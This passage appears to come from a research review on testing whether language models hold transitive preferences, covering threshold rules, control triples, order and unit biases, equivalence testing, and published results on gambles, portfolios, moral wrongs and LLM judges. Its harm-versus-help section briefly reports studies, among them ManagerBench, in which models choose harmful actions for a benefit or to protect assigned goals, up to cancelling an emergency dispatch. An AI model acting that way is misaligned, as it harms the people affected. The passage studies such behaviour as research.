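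The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models' choices, so the threshold estimate needs counterbalancing as much as the test does. Most models moved closer to maximising expected payoff when asked for a one-sentence explanation, and many moved away again when asked for a mathematical explanation. The estimate and the test should therefore ask for answers in the same form.

One way to detect calculation is to use two sets of gambles in which expected value runs in opposite directions. Two sets that Song and colleagues took from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober happen to do this:

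| | Lowest chance (7/24) | Highest chance (11/24) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | $25.43 | $20.35 | Rises from $7.42 to $9.33 |
| Second set | $31.99 | $16.19 | Falls from $9.33 to $7.42 |

A model that calculates will always take the better chance in the first set and the larger prize in the second, so it will not cycle in either. A model with a threshold on the chance of winning should cycle on the same triples in both sets, because both sets use the same chances.

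Lists of past payoffs are the closest text equivalent of Tversky's spinner. When Ge and colleagues used them, all the leading models became less like the maximiser and more like people, though the change was small for most of the reasoning models. The lists in that study were random samples, so the number of wins did not always match the odds. For Tversky's gambles, a researcher could instead write lists of 24 payoffs with exactly 7 wins, 8 wins and so on. A model could still count the wins, so the safest choice may be to avoid gambles and use attributes that have no standard formula for combining them, such as an applicant's ability and social skills.

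### Gambles the model may have seen before

Tversky's gambles appear in many papers about transitivity, so a model may have learned them in training, along with what people chose and why those choices were inconsistent. It might then repeat the famous cycle or avoid it, and either result would be weak evidence of how the model chooses between unfamiliar options. Ge and colleagues therefore wrote gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them.

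A test of whether a model has memorised a text needs its own control. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a quiz in which two models tried to pick out the original description of a place from among several altered versions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. One of the models, Jev-1.14, picked the original 28.6% of the time, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because it scored 30.6% on unpublished descriptions. It probably beat chance because unaltered text reads more naturally.

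The quiz is less useful for Tversky's gambles, because there is only one famous list and a model could choose it over altered lists for many reasons. The quiz would also miss a model that recognises the pattern but not the exact numbers. A better check is to test the model on both the original gambles and a new set that changes the numbers and setting but keeps the same spacing relative to the model's threshold. If the model cycles only on the famous set, it is probably reproducing something from its training data.

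### How the numbers are written

A model's threshold may depend on how the question expresses a difference. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes how models have treated 9.11 as larger than 9.9. It links the mistake to the way models split text into fragments, such as "9", "." and "11" for 9.11. Even a model that gets this example right may detect some differences more reliably than others.

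Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. The models were accurate when the lengths were very different, but made many more mistakes when the lengths were close. To find out why, the researchers tried to predict how strongly one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, favoured each answer. On close comparisons, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation, while two cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%.

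A model could seem to ignore a small difference in length because it is comparing the digits rather than the lengths themselves. If the researcher rewrote the same options in other units, the cycles might move or disappear. The simplest precaution is to give every option in a series the same unit and number of digits.

Simplifying fractions can hide the equal steps between them. Tversky's odds, for example, would become 7/24, 1/3, 3/8, 5/12 and 11/24. Some of Song and colleagues' sample questions do simplify 8/24 to 1/3. Percentages with two decimal places, such as 29.17% and 33.33%, keep the order clear but make a small difference look precise. The researcher should estimate the threshold in the format the test will use, then repeat the whole procedure in another format to see whether the same triples still cycle.

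Before testing for cycles, the researcher can also ask the model which option has the better chance of winning, to help tell whether it misreads a difference or notices it and sets it aside. If the model answers correctly for every pair, misreading is unlikely to explain any cycles. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may still represent the difference internally. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found that models generally got worse at stating which of two numbers in different notations was larger as the numbers grew larger or longer. But simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could still identify the larger number accurately.

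### Harm, help and other values

The same method could apply to values that matter for AI safety, such as avoiding harm and being helpful, but it is difficult to find steps of a known size for these values.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in the role of a manager who must choose between a harmful option that achieves a goal and a safe option that performs worse. The harmful option affected 5% or 15% of people and brought a benefit of 10% or 50%. Every model avoided the harmful option more often when it affected more people. A larger benefit made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Qwen models more willing to cause harm, but had little effect on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

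Benefit would therefore be a risky second attribute for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, since it might not decide the model's choice even when the model ignored the difference in harm. The study also cannot locate a threshold, because it compared harming 5% or 15% of people only with harming no one. A planned test could offer three options that harm 5%, 10% and 15% of people, with more benefit from the more harmful ones. Every option would harm some people, so the model's choices would depend on how it compares different amounts of harm.

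Some harms are hard to put into numbers. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses written descriptions of harm at three levels. In one example, the lowest level is delaying non-urgent help for ten minutes, the middle level is withholding urgent help so that someone is seriously injured, and the highest is cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. These levels are easy to rank, but we cannot tell whether the two steps between them are equal. Numerical labels do not solve this problem. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) has GPT-4.1 score helpfulness from 0 to 1 and uses labels from 0 to 3 for the severity of harm, but a move from 0 to 1 in severity may be much smaller than a move from 2 to 3.

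The steps between levels of harm can be unequal, because the threshold rule only requires the model to ignore the difference between adjacent levels and act on the difference between the lowest and highest. A researcher can check this by offering slightly more help with the more harmful option in each pair. If the model chooses the more helpful option in both adjacent pairs but the less harmful option when the harms are furthest apart, the three levels should form a cycle. The test itself would then use the same levels of harm with new amounts of help. Under the threshold rule, the amounts don't matter as long as the more harmful option is always the more helpful one.

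Asking about each value separately is unlikely to work as well. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used 15 standard tests to estimate how much models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflicted. The test results did not consistently predict how the models played, but estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others. Players in these games also have to guess what a partner will do, so the mismatch may partly reflect strategy. Even so, researchers should use choices in which more help comes with more harm to estimate how much harm a model will overlook.

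## Which control triples should show no cycle?

A model that cycles on delivery plans X, Y and Z may be ignoring small differences in reliability, but it may also be answering almost at random, favouring whichever plan comes first, or misreading the numbers. Each control triple should rule out one of these other causes. It leaves that cause in place but changes the gaps so that the threshold rule no longer predicts a cycle.

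### Smaller and larger versions of the same plans

The most useful controls shrink or stretch every gap between the plans by the same factor. The half-size set halves the gaps, and the double-size set doubles them. Suppose again that the chooser cares most about reliability and ignores differences of up to 4 points.

| Set | X | Y | Z | Reliability gaps | Threshold rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
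| Half-size | 80%, $300 | 81.5%, $250 | 83%, $200 | 1.5, 1.5 and 3 | Ranking X, Y, Z |
| Critical | 80%, $300 | 83%, $200 | 86%, $100 | 3, 3 and 6 | Cycle |
| Double-size | 80%, $500 | 86%, $300 | 92%, $100 | 6, 6 and 12 | Ranking Z, Y, X |

In the half-size set, the chooser ignores every gap in reliability and chooses by savings. In the double-size set, every gap exceeds the threshold, so the chooser chooses by reliability. Only the critical set has gaps on both sides of the threshold.

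These predictions hold for any threshold from 3 up to just under 6 points. A threshold from 1.5 up to just under 3 would move the cycle to the half-size set, and one from 6 up to just under 12 would move it to the double-size set. A cycle in the wrong set would count as a failed prediction but would suggest a better estimate of the threshold for the next test.

Random errors would produce a different pattern. All three sets have the same exchange rate, $33.33 in savings per point of reliability. Suppose a chooser with no threshold values a point at $35 and is therefore nearly indifferent among the plans. In the critical set, Y is then worth $5 more than X, and Z is worth $10 more than X. If the chooser picks the better plan 62% of the time when it leads by $5 and 73% when it leads by $10, as on a logistic curve, it cycles 21% of the time. Halving the gaps halves the leads, which brings the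 choices closer to 50/50 and raises the cycle rate to 24%.

The table compares this chooser with two others. Each cell gives the chance of a cycle in the predicted direction, followed by the chance of one in the opposite direction, when the chooser answers each pair once.

| Chooser | Half-size | Critical | Double-size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-point threshold, 10% errors | 8.1%, 0.9% | 72.9%, 0.1% | 0.9%, 8.1% |
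| $35 a point, nearly indifferent | 11.9%, 11.9% | 10.4%, 10.4% | 6.4%, 6.4% |
| Savings only, 10% errors | 8.1%, 0.9% | 8.1%, 0.9% | 8.1%, 0.9% |

The direction of the cycles is not enough to identify the threshold rule, since nine in ten cycles from the chooser who looks only at savings also run the predicted way. The half-size set helps separate the two, because this chooser cycles just as often there, while the threshold rule predicts a ranking. The double-size set is a weaker check on noise, because the nearly indifferent chooser also cycles less there.

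"No cycle" in a control therefore means no more cycles than errors would produce. Even the threshold chooser cycles on 9% of the half-size triples.

The outer plans in the half-size set are the same as X and Y in the critical set, so the researcher should count the choice between them only once as evidence. Because 81.5% has a decimal place, every set should give reliability to one decimal place (80.0%, 83.0% and so on). A second half-size set, with reliability of 83.0%, 84.5% and 86.0% and savings of $200, $150 and $100, would cover the upper part of the range in case the threshold is different there.

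### Why the exchange rate should stay the same

A simpler control would keep the savings at $300, $200 and $100 and shrink only the reliability gaps, to 80%, 81% and 82%. The threshold rule again predicts the ranking X, Y, Z. But each point of reliability now costs $100 in savings. The chooser who values a point at $35 is no longer close to indifferent, because X is worth $65 more than Y and $130 more than Z. This chooser therefore hardly ever makes an error and cycles less than once in 100,000 tries.

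Although this chooser has no threshold, a researcher would then find cycles on 21% of the critical triples and practically none on the controls, which would look like evidence for a threshold.

The academic's control contracts have this weakness, because they cut the extra pay for a lower rank from $500 to $100. Tversky's Set II has it too, because it doubled the steps in the chance of winning but kept the prize steps at 25 cents. Such controls can still detect a chooser that errs equally often on easy and hard choices, like the savings-only chooser in the table.

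### One attribute equal, or one plan better on both

Other controls remove the trade-off. If plans X, Y and Z are all 83% reliable and save $300, $200 and $100 respectively, every rule predicts the ranking X, Y, Z. Cycles here would mean the model compares savings unreliably or isn't using them.

Triples with equal savings are a poor no-cycle control because a threshold can cause cycles on them. Suppose plans X, Y and Z all save $200 and are 80%, 83% and 86% reliable. A chooser with a fixed value per point always takes the more reliable plan, and so does one that squares the differences. A threshold chooser ignores the 3-point gaps, and the plans don't differ in any other way. If it breaks ties at random, it takes X over Y half the time, Y over Z half the time, and Z over X every time, so it cycles on a quarter of the triples. These triples are more useful for testing whether a model gives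 a 3-point difference any weight when savings are equal.

In a dominance control, one plan in each pair is better on both attributes. The plans might offer 80% and $100, 83% and $200, and 86% and $300. All the rules discussed so far rank the third plan highest and the first plan lowest. Buchanan and Foster gave 12 models pairs of portfolios in which one had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. After Buchanan and Foster corrected for the order of the options, every model favoured the better portfolio in every pair.

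People are less reliable. In an experiment where 220 people judged each problem four times, Birnbaum found that they chose the worse option at rates of 4% or more, and that about 3% of preferences were cyclic after correcting for errors. If a model cycled on critical triples about as often as it failed a dominance control, response errors could explain both.

Passing a dominance control is only weak evidence that a model chooses consistently, because the choice is easy. A model can get all of these controls right and still choose erratically when the options are close in value.

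### Changing the order, labels and units

Buchanan and Foster gave models a choice between two identical portfolios, labeled A and B. Nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. The same bias could decide a choice between two nearly tied plans, as in the half-size set.

Order affects ordinary comparisons too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the positions of two summaries changed four models' forced-choice verdicts in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the setup. Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the options in 30 sets of moral choices, and in eight of them this changed whether the model's majority preferences fitted a ranking.

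Averaging the log odds from the two orders, as Buchanan and Foster do, can correct for order without making real preferences look weaker. Suppose a model prefers X to Y by odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and coming first multiplies an option's odds by 9. The odds for X are then 81 to 1 when it comes first and 1 to 1 when it comes second. Averaging the two probabilities gives 74%, while averaging the log odds gives odds of √(81 × 1), or 9 to 1, which is the original 90%. The correction is exact only if the bias multiplies the odds by the same amount in both orders.

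A real cycle should remain under these checks, unlike in the half-size and double-size sets. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the labels A and B with random ones, they found no meaningful difference in their results.

The researcher could change the units by describing the plans as delivering 800, 830 and 860 parcels per 1,000 on time and saving $3,600, $2,400 and $1,200 a year. The plans are the same, so a model that applies a threshold to reliability itself should show the same cycle, but one that applies a threshold to the printed numbers might not. Even the way a unit is written can affect a model's answers. Sasaki and colleagues found that models tended to compare lengths more accurately when the question used "centimeter" than when it used "cm".

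The researcher can also list savings before reliability. If the cycle then reverses, the model may be treating whichever attribute comes first as the main one.

### Telling a threshold from squared differences

The half-size and double-size sets cannot distinguish the threshold rule from the additive-difference rule that squares the reliability gap. This additive-difference rule calculates the reliability advantage as the squared gap divided by 15, and the savings advantage as the dollar difference divided by 100.

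| Set | Neighbouring plans: reliability against savings | Outer plans: reliability against savings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-size | 0.15 against 0.5 | 0.6 against 1 | Ranking X, Y, Z |
| Critical | 0.6 against 1 | 2.4 against 2 | Cycle |
| Double-size | 2.4 against 2 | 9.6 against 4 | Ranking Z, Y, X |

These are exactly the threshold rule's predictions. The three sets contain only four gap sizes (1.5, 3, 6 and 12 points), all at the same exchange rate. Any rule that picks the cheaper plan at gaps of up to 3 points and the more reliable plan at gaps of 6 points or more makes the same predictions.

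To tell the two rules apart, the researcher has to change the savings while keeping the reliability gap fixed. X and Z are 6 points apart, which the squared rule values at $240. X currently saves $200 more than Z, so both rules choose Z. If X's saving rises from $300 to $400, the difference becomes $300, so the squared rule switches to X. The threshold rule would still choose Z even if X saved $1,000 more.

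The same test works in reverse for small gaps. Under the squared rule, the 3 points between X and Y are worth $60. If X saves only $40 more than Y, a model following that rule chooses Y, while one following the threshold rule still chooses X.

Combining the two changes gives whole triples on which the rules disagree. Here reliability stays at 80%, 83% and 86%, and only the step in savings changes:

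| Savings lost at each step | Threshold rule | Squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | Cycle | Ranking Z, Y, X |
| $100 | Cycle | Cycle |
| $130 | Cycle | Ranking X, Y, Z |

Changing the exchange rate helps this test because cycles caused by near-indifference should almost disappear at $50 and $130. Cycles that persist at all three steps would therefore be good evidence for a threshold.

A real model's additive-difference rule would probably not switch at exactly $240, so the researcher should keep increasing the saving well beyond that. If the choice switches reliably at any point, the model is not following a strict threshold rule. If it never switches, the model might still be weighing savings against reliability, but at an exchange rate outside the tested range.

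People have mostly failed this kind of test. Birnbaum (2010), in *Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making*, calls the principle *priority dominance*: once the main attribute decides a choice, no change in the other attributes can reverse it. He gave 238 students two choices like these:

| | Safe gamble | Risky gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 10% chance of $98, otherwise $20 | 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing |
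| Second choice | 10% chance of $22, otherwise $20 | 99% chance of $100, otherwise nothing |

In both choices, the worst outcome is $20 for the safe gamble and nothing for the other. If the worst outcome is someone's main attribute and a $20 difference is enough to decide the first choice, they should take the safe gamble both times. After correcting for errors, Birnbaum estimates that 93% preferred the safe gamble in the first choice and only 10% in the second.

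Different people might have different main attributes, so Birnbaum included a similar pair of choices for the chance of winning and another for the best prize. Someone who follows the threshold rule can reverse on some of these pairs, but not on the one that holds their main attribute fixed. Among the 119 students who gave the same answers to the whole set twice, 96 reversed on all three pairs. Only 15 gave answers that fitted any of the 480 versions of the rule he considered.

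Birnbaum also tested whether two changes that are too small to matter separately can reverse a choice together. In the baseline choice, a risky gamble offered a 90% chance of $100 and otherwise $50, while a safe gamble offered equal chances of $51 and $50. Only 11% of 242 students chose the safe gamble. This rose to 33% when the chance of $100 was cut to 10%, and to 22% when the chance stayed at 90% but the lowest prizes fell to $0 in the risky gamble and $10 in the safe one. With both changes, 79% chose the safe gamble. Ninety-nine students switched only when both changes were present, which no version of the threshold rule allows in this design. A researcher could adapt this test to a model by adding a third attribute, such as speed, to the delivery plans.

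### Showing that cycles are absent

A small experiment can easily miss cycles, so a non-significant result does not show that a control has none. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends an *equivalence test* instead. Before collecting data, the researcher sets a margin for effects too small to matter. The test checks whether a confidence interval for the effect lies entirely inside that margin. At the usual 5% level, the researcher uses the 90% interval, because the test checks each end separately at 5%.

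When the prediction is that cycles should vanish, only the upper limit on the cycle rate matters. If a share *r* of half-size triples produced cycles, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With *r* at 3% and *n* at 100, this is just under 5%, so 100 trials without a cycle still allow a rate of about 3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the general version, known as the rule of three, in which the upper 95% limit after no events in *n* trials is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without an event, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

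The margin must allow for ordinary errors. The threshold chooser with 10% errors would produce about nine cycles in 100 half-size trials, which gives an upper limit of about 15%. This chooser would wrongly fail with a margin of 5%. A margin of 20% would be reasonable, since the same chooser should cycle on 73% of the critical triples.

Changing the order, labels or units should neither raise nor lower the cycle rate, so these controls need a two-sided test. Suppose 70% of triples produce cycles in both the original units and the new ones, and the researcher wants to show that the rates differ by less than 10 points. With 100 separate triples in each version, the 90% interval extends almost 11 points either way, so the test fails even if the observed rates are identical. With 200 in each, it extends 7.5 points. Using the same triples in both versions would usually narrow the interval further.

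Some studies of language models report the tightest margin their data support instead of fixing one in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this so that researchers don't choose the margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats these margins only as limits on how large an effect could be, and advises reading a result with a very wide margin as inconclusive. The same rule makes sense for control triples, because a researcher who picks the margin after seeing the data can always find one that passes.

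These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated tests of the same triple are not independent. If a model never cycles on ten triples, each tested 100 times, as many as 26% of similar triples could still produce cycles, because the 1,000 results cover only ten triples. Testing 100 different triples once each would lower that limit to 3% if none cycled.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates variation due to the items, the prompt wording and repeated runs. More runs reduce only the last of these. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) likewise argues that, for models that grade text, agreement between runs of one prompt supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model. It also warns that a rewording that adds a criterion is a different test.

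A general claim about a model's threshold therefore needs many triples with new starting values and subjects, such as internet plans or hotel rooms. The researcher should first estimate the threshold for each subject. Each critical triple should have its own half-size and double-size versions, so that differences between subjects affect all three sets equally.

### A preregistered test on a related question

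Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) show how to set these rules in advance. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, they tested Jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and decision rules before taking any measurements. They found that adding a third option changed the odds between the first two, but they didn't test for cycles.

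They also asked the model to choose between two options, either alone or in the same call as other questions, including up to 128 unrelated ones, and expected this to make no difference. To pass, a condition needed a 90% interval for the average change in probability that lay within 0.02 of zero, and a typical change for a single item below 0.01. The second requirement matters because large changes in opposite directions could average out to zero. Cycles in opposite directions could cancel in the same way, so a test on control triples should count cycles in both directions.

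Rajput and colleagues used 1,000 items and asked each question three times. They averaged the repeats so that each item counted once. All nine conditions passed easily, with average changes below 0.0006.

They were more careful about a result for which they had set no equivalence margin. Adding an option similar to the correct answer shifted the log-odds by 0.008, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to 0.035. That interval falls well within the margin of 0.10 that they had registered for a different comparison, but they still described the result as "a null not rejected, not an equivalence".

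They also shuffled all the main experiments together and repeated the baseline questions at the end to check for drift. Their account ran out of credit after 210,505 of the 284,463 main calls, which stopped the run for about six hours. Because the order was random, the interruption did not affect one condition more than another, and the repeated questions showed no drift. Shuffling critical and control triples together would protect a planned cycle test in the same way.

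## What have language models done in tests of transitivity?

Language models rarely show preference cycles when they choose between gambles or investment portfolios. They look less consistent when they compare moral wrongs, and models that grade text are inconsistent enough to change the results of a benchmark. Part of this difference comes from how researchers score the choices. One team fails a set of choices if it contains a single cycle among 35 triples, while another requires substantial evidence of cycles from repeated answers.

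### Ten Llama models and Tversky's gambles

The 2025 study by Song and colleagues comes closest to a planned test, because it used gambles from earlier experiments on transitivity in people. Three of the five sets of gambles were Tversky's, and the other two came from Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. The study tested ten Llama models. Five were base models, which continue a text, and five were chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to answer users.

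Each set has five gambles, which make ten pairs. Song and colleagues gave the models every pair in both orders and in six formats. The chance of winning was a fraction or a percentage, and the prize was a number alone, followed by "dollars", or with a dollar sign. They asked each question with ten random seeds, which gave 60,000 choices. For each combination of model, set and format, they pooled the two orders, so each pair had 20 answers. They calculated one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and another for a mixture of orderings.

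Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors were substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against a mixture and one against the weak condition. The combination that failed the weak condition also failed the mixture test, so 10 of the 300 combinations failed at least one test.

All the failures came from chat or instruct models, and Llama 3 8B Instruct accounted for seven of the 11. Six occurred when the chance was a percentage and the prize had a dollar sign, even though the gambles were the same in every format. Tversky's original gambles produced just one failure:

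| Gambles | Bayes factors against transitivity |
|---|---|
| Tversky, Set I | 1 |
| Tversky, Set II | 3 |
| Tversky, Set III | 1 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, expected value rises with the chance of winning | 2 |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober, expected value falls with the chance of winning | 4 |

Most of these failures are little evidence of cycles. Nine of the ten combinations showed no substantial evidence against the weak condition, so the majority choices may still fit a ranking. A chooser with one ranking who makes more errors on some pairs than others could produce the same result.

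Passing the mixture test is not strong evidence of consistent preferences either. Suppose a model always picks whichever gamble comes first. When the two orders are pooled, it has chosen each gamble in every pair 10 times out of 20. Its Bayes factor for a mixture would be about 19, close to the maximum of 20, because probabilities of 50% are far from violating the triangle inequality. A model that followed one ranking without error would get a much lower factor. Its triangle sums would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, exactly at the limit, so the data could not rule out a small violation.

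This may be why only the chat and instruct models failed. Song and colleagues suggest that the extra training made those models' answers more variable. The base models may also have barely compared the gambles, giving answers too close to 50/50 to fail. In one example, Llama 3 8B continued the prompt by choosing gamble 1, then gamble 2, then neither. Song and colleagues prevented such replies by limiting the models to a single token (a word or fragment of a word). The base models' choices consistently favoured a mixture over the weak condition, as answers near 50/50 would.

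The results are still good evidence that these models had no strong cycles on these gambles. A model that ignored differences of one to three steps in the chance of winning, and followed that rule 90% of the time in both orders, would make each predicted choice about 18 times out of 20. Both tests would easily detect the resulting cycles.

Song and colleagues looked for any violation of transitivity. They did not estimate a threshold for each model, predict which triples should cycle, check which way the cycles ran, or include matched controls. A model sensitive to a single-step difference would have appeared perfectly consistent, but might have cycled on gambles with smaller steps.

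Their printed list of gambles also differs from Tversky's in Set II. Gamble D has a 10/24 chance of $4.24, where Tversky had a 14/24 chance of $4.25. Gamble E has an 11/24 chance of $4.00, where Tversky had a 16/24 chance. As printed, C has a higher chance of a larger payoff than either D or E, and B pays more than D with the same chance, so three of the ten pairs involve no trade-off.

The printed gambles also change the predicted cycles. A chooser who ignores differences of up to 2/24 should cycle on ABC, BCD and CDE with Tversky's gambles, but on ABC, ABE and ADE with the printed ones. If the mistake is only in the printed list, it does not affect the results. A smaller problem is that one number appears twice in the list of random seeds. If the models ran with that list, one of the 20 answers for each pair is probably a copy of another.

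### Investment portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models on triples of portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk. The seven open models, whose internal scores researchers can read, compared 180 triples. After correcting for order, Buchanan and Foster scored only the triples in which the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and checked whether the third choice agreed with it. Random choices would fail half of these triples, compared with a quarter of all triples, because the scoring leaves out every ranking that puts B first or last.

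Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had no cycles. Seven other models had cycles in between 0.6% and 4.3% of the scored triples, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had them in 14.3%. The range Buchanan and Foster give in the text leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5. They estimated the Claude and GPT models' probabilities from 25 answers per question, so chance could have reversed some close choices.

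The rates also depended on the wording. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open models with a compact list of each portfolio's figures, and with a version that replaced words such as "choose" with "select". The table gives the share of scored triples that formed cycles for four of the models:

| Model | Standard wording | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.6% | 10.7% | 5.7% |
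| Gemma 2 9B | 1.4% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.3% | 6.0% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 3.4% | 0% |

No wording was best for every model. If a researcher used one wording for critical triples and another for controls, the wording alone could produce more cycles in one group.

In a third of the comparisons, one portfolio was better on both attributes, so the choice was easy. Another third involved a real trade-off, and the rest were near-ties between portfolios that should be about equally attractive. Buchanan and Foster counted how often an open model picked the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both attributes, but it happened in 14% of the trade-offs and 42% of the near-ties. Cycles are most likely among near-ties, where a small bias can decide the choice.

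Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, meaning they trained it further on a narrow task, to score portfolios by a formula with a fixed level of risk aversion. The training also penalised cycles. Afterwards, the formula explained 99.4% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one portfolio over another, yet 5 of its 120 scored triples (4.2%) formed cycles, compared with 0.6% before the training. A second version, trained to be almost indifferent to risk, produced no cycles. Small departures from a single score can therefore produce a cycle rate of a few per cent.

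Buchanan and Foster did not space these portfolios around any model's threshold, so their results cannot rule out a threshold rule. They also report the number of cycles, but not whether the cycles ran in a consistent direction.

### Consistent rankings and inconsistent amounts

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven models chose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of people or animals. The results section reports that "transitivity checks also passed", but gives no cycle rate. The study's fitted rankings predicted choices with 94.4% accuracy, which could still allow many cycles. If a chooser had a single ranking and the other 5.6% of choices were random errors, about 5% of triples would form cycles. The true rate would probably be lower, because errors tend to occur between closely ranked options, and a cycle needs even the highest- and lowest-ranked of the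 three options to be close.

The same study checked whether each model ranked outcomes sensibly when only the number saved changed. The correlation between the number saved and the fitted score averaged 0.9998. This check is about as easy as a dominance control, since saving 60 giraffes is plainly better than saving one.

A model can rank options consistently and still assign them inconsistent values. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. In one question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they presented two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

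A model's answers should agree with each other. If it values one hotel room at $200 and another at $250, it should also judge that the person would pay $50 more for the second. Ford and colleagues found large disagreements that repeated questioning did not remove, especially between the two types of question. These disagreements do not imply a cycle, because a model that put the difference at $20 would be inconsistent about the amount but would still rank the second room higher.

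However, asking a model how much money an improvement is worth could reveal a rule that produces cycles, even before any cycle appears. A model that followed the squared rule for delivery plans would value an increase in reliability from 80% to 83% at $60 and an increase from 83% to 86% at $60, but it would value the full increase from 80% to 86% at $240, twice the sum of the two steps.

Ford and colleagues include a check of this kind, which compares one direct answer with the sum of answers along a path. To identify the squared rule, a researcher would have to show both that the check fails and that the gap between the direct answer and the sum grows as the rule predicts.

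### Moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues gave five models short descriptions of two situations at a time and asked which was morally worse. Each situation violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one block, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), a morgue employee eats pizza off a dead body (sanctity), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty).

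Seven situations make 21 pairs. The six blocks ranged from the most to the least severe, and each appeared in two orders, so every model produced 12 sets of choices. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets, followed by DeepSeek V3.2 with nine.

Only eight sets had firm rankings, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked situation with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. Six of these came from GPT-5.2 and none from DeepSeek, which had nine rankings overall. A mixture of orderings fitted 13 sets, including five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but none from Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick.

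These results are far from random. Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices match a ranking, so coin flips would almost never produce one. Although 24 sets (40%) failed, the share of triples that form cycles is lower, because seven situations form 35 triples and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. A set with one cycle would still have 97% of its triples in order.

The mixture test is strict because Wasson and colleagues read exact probabilities from the models, so even a tiny violation counts. Suppose a model chooses X over Y with probability 0.95, Y over Z with probability 0.95, and X over Z with probability 0.89. The triangle sum is 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.89 = 1.01, which is above the limit of 1, so the set fails. Twenty sampled answers per pair could not distinguish this model from one that satisfies the inequality. This is one reason the mixture fitted so few of Wasson and colleagues'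 sets, while only ten of Song and colleagues' 300 combinations gave substantial evidence against it.

Presentation order had a large effect. Each of the five models judged six blocks in both orders, giving 30 comparisons. The ranking or the set of cycles changed in 26 of them. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders for three blocks, DeepSeek for one, and the other three models for none.

Testing pairs in only one order can be misleading. In the block with the squirrel, Grok 4.1 Fast's choices fitted a ranking in each order, but the two rankings differed. In the first, physical care was worst and loyalty least bad. When the order of every pair was reversed, emotional care was worst and sanctity least bad, while physical care was only sixth worst. In 18 of the 21 pairs, Grok chose the option in the same position both times, so the result reversed.

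If a test always lists situations in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first one in each pair will look perfectly transitive. It will appear to rank the situations in that sequence, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking.

Averaging could make a model's choices look more orderly than they were. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical care worst and loyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Even after averaging, Llama 4 had cycles in about a third of its 35 triples, compared with the quarter that coin flips would produce on average.

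Even a stable ranking would be hard to interpret, because the situations differ in severity as well as in the principle they violate. People's average severity ratings for situations in the same block differ by up to about one point on a five-point scale, and people rate the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every block. A model that put physical care first might therefore be responding to severity rather than to the principle. Wasson and colleagues did not check whether the models would match the situations to the same principles as people do or give them similar severity ratings.

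### Models that grade text

Developers often use a language model to judge the answers of other models. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, the judge compares each model's answers with those of one baseline model. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that judges' preferences violate transitivity, and that the ranking therefore depends on which model is the baseline.

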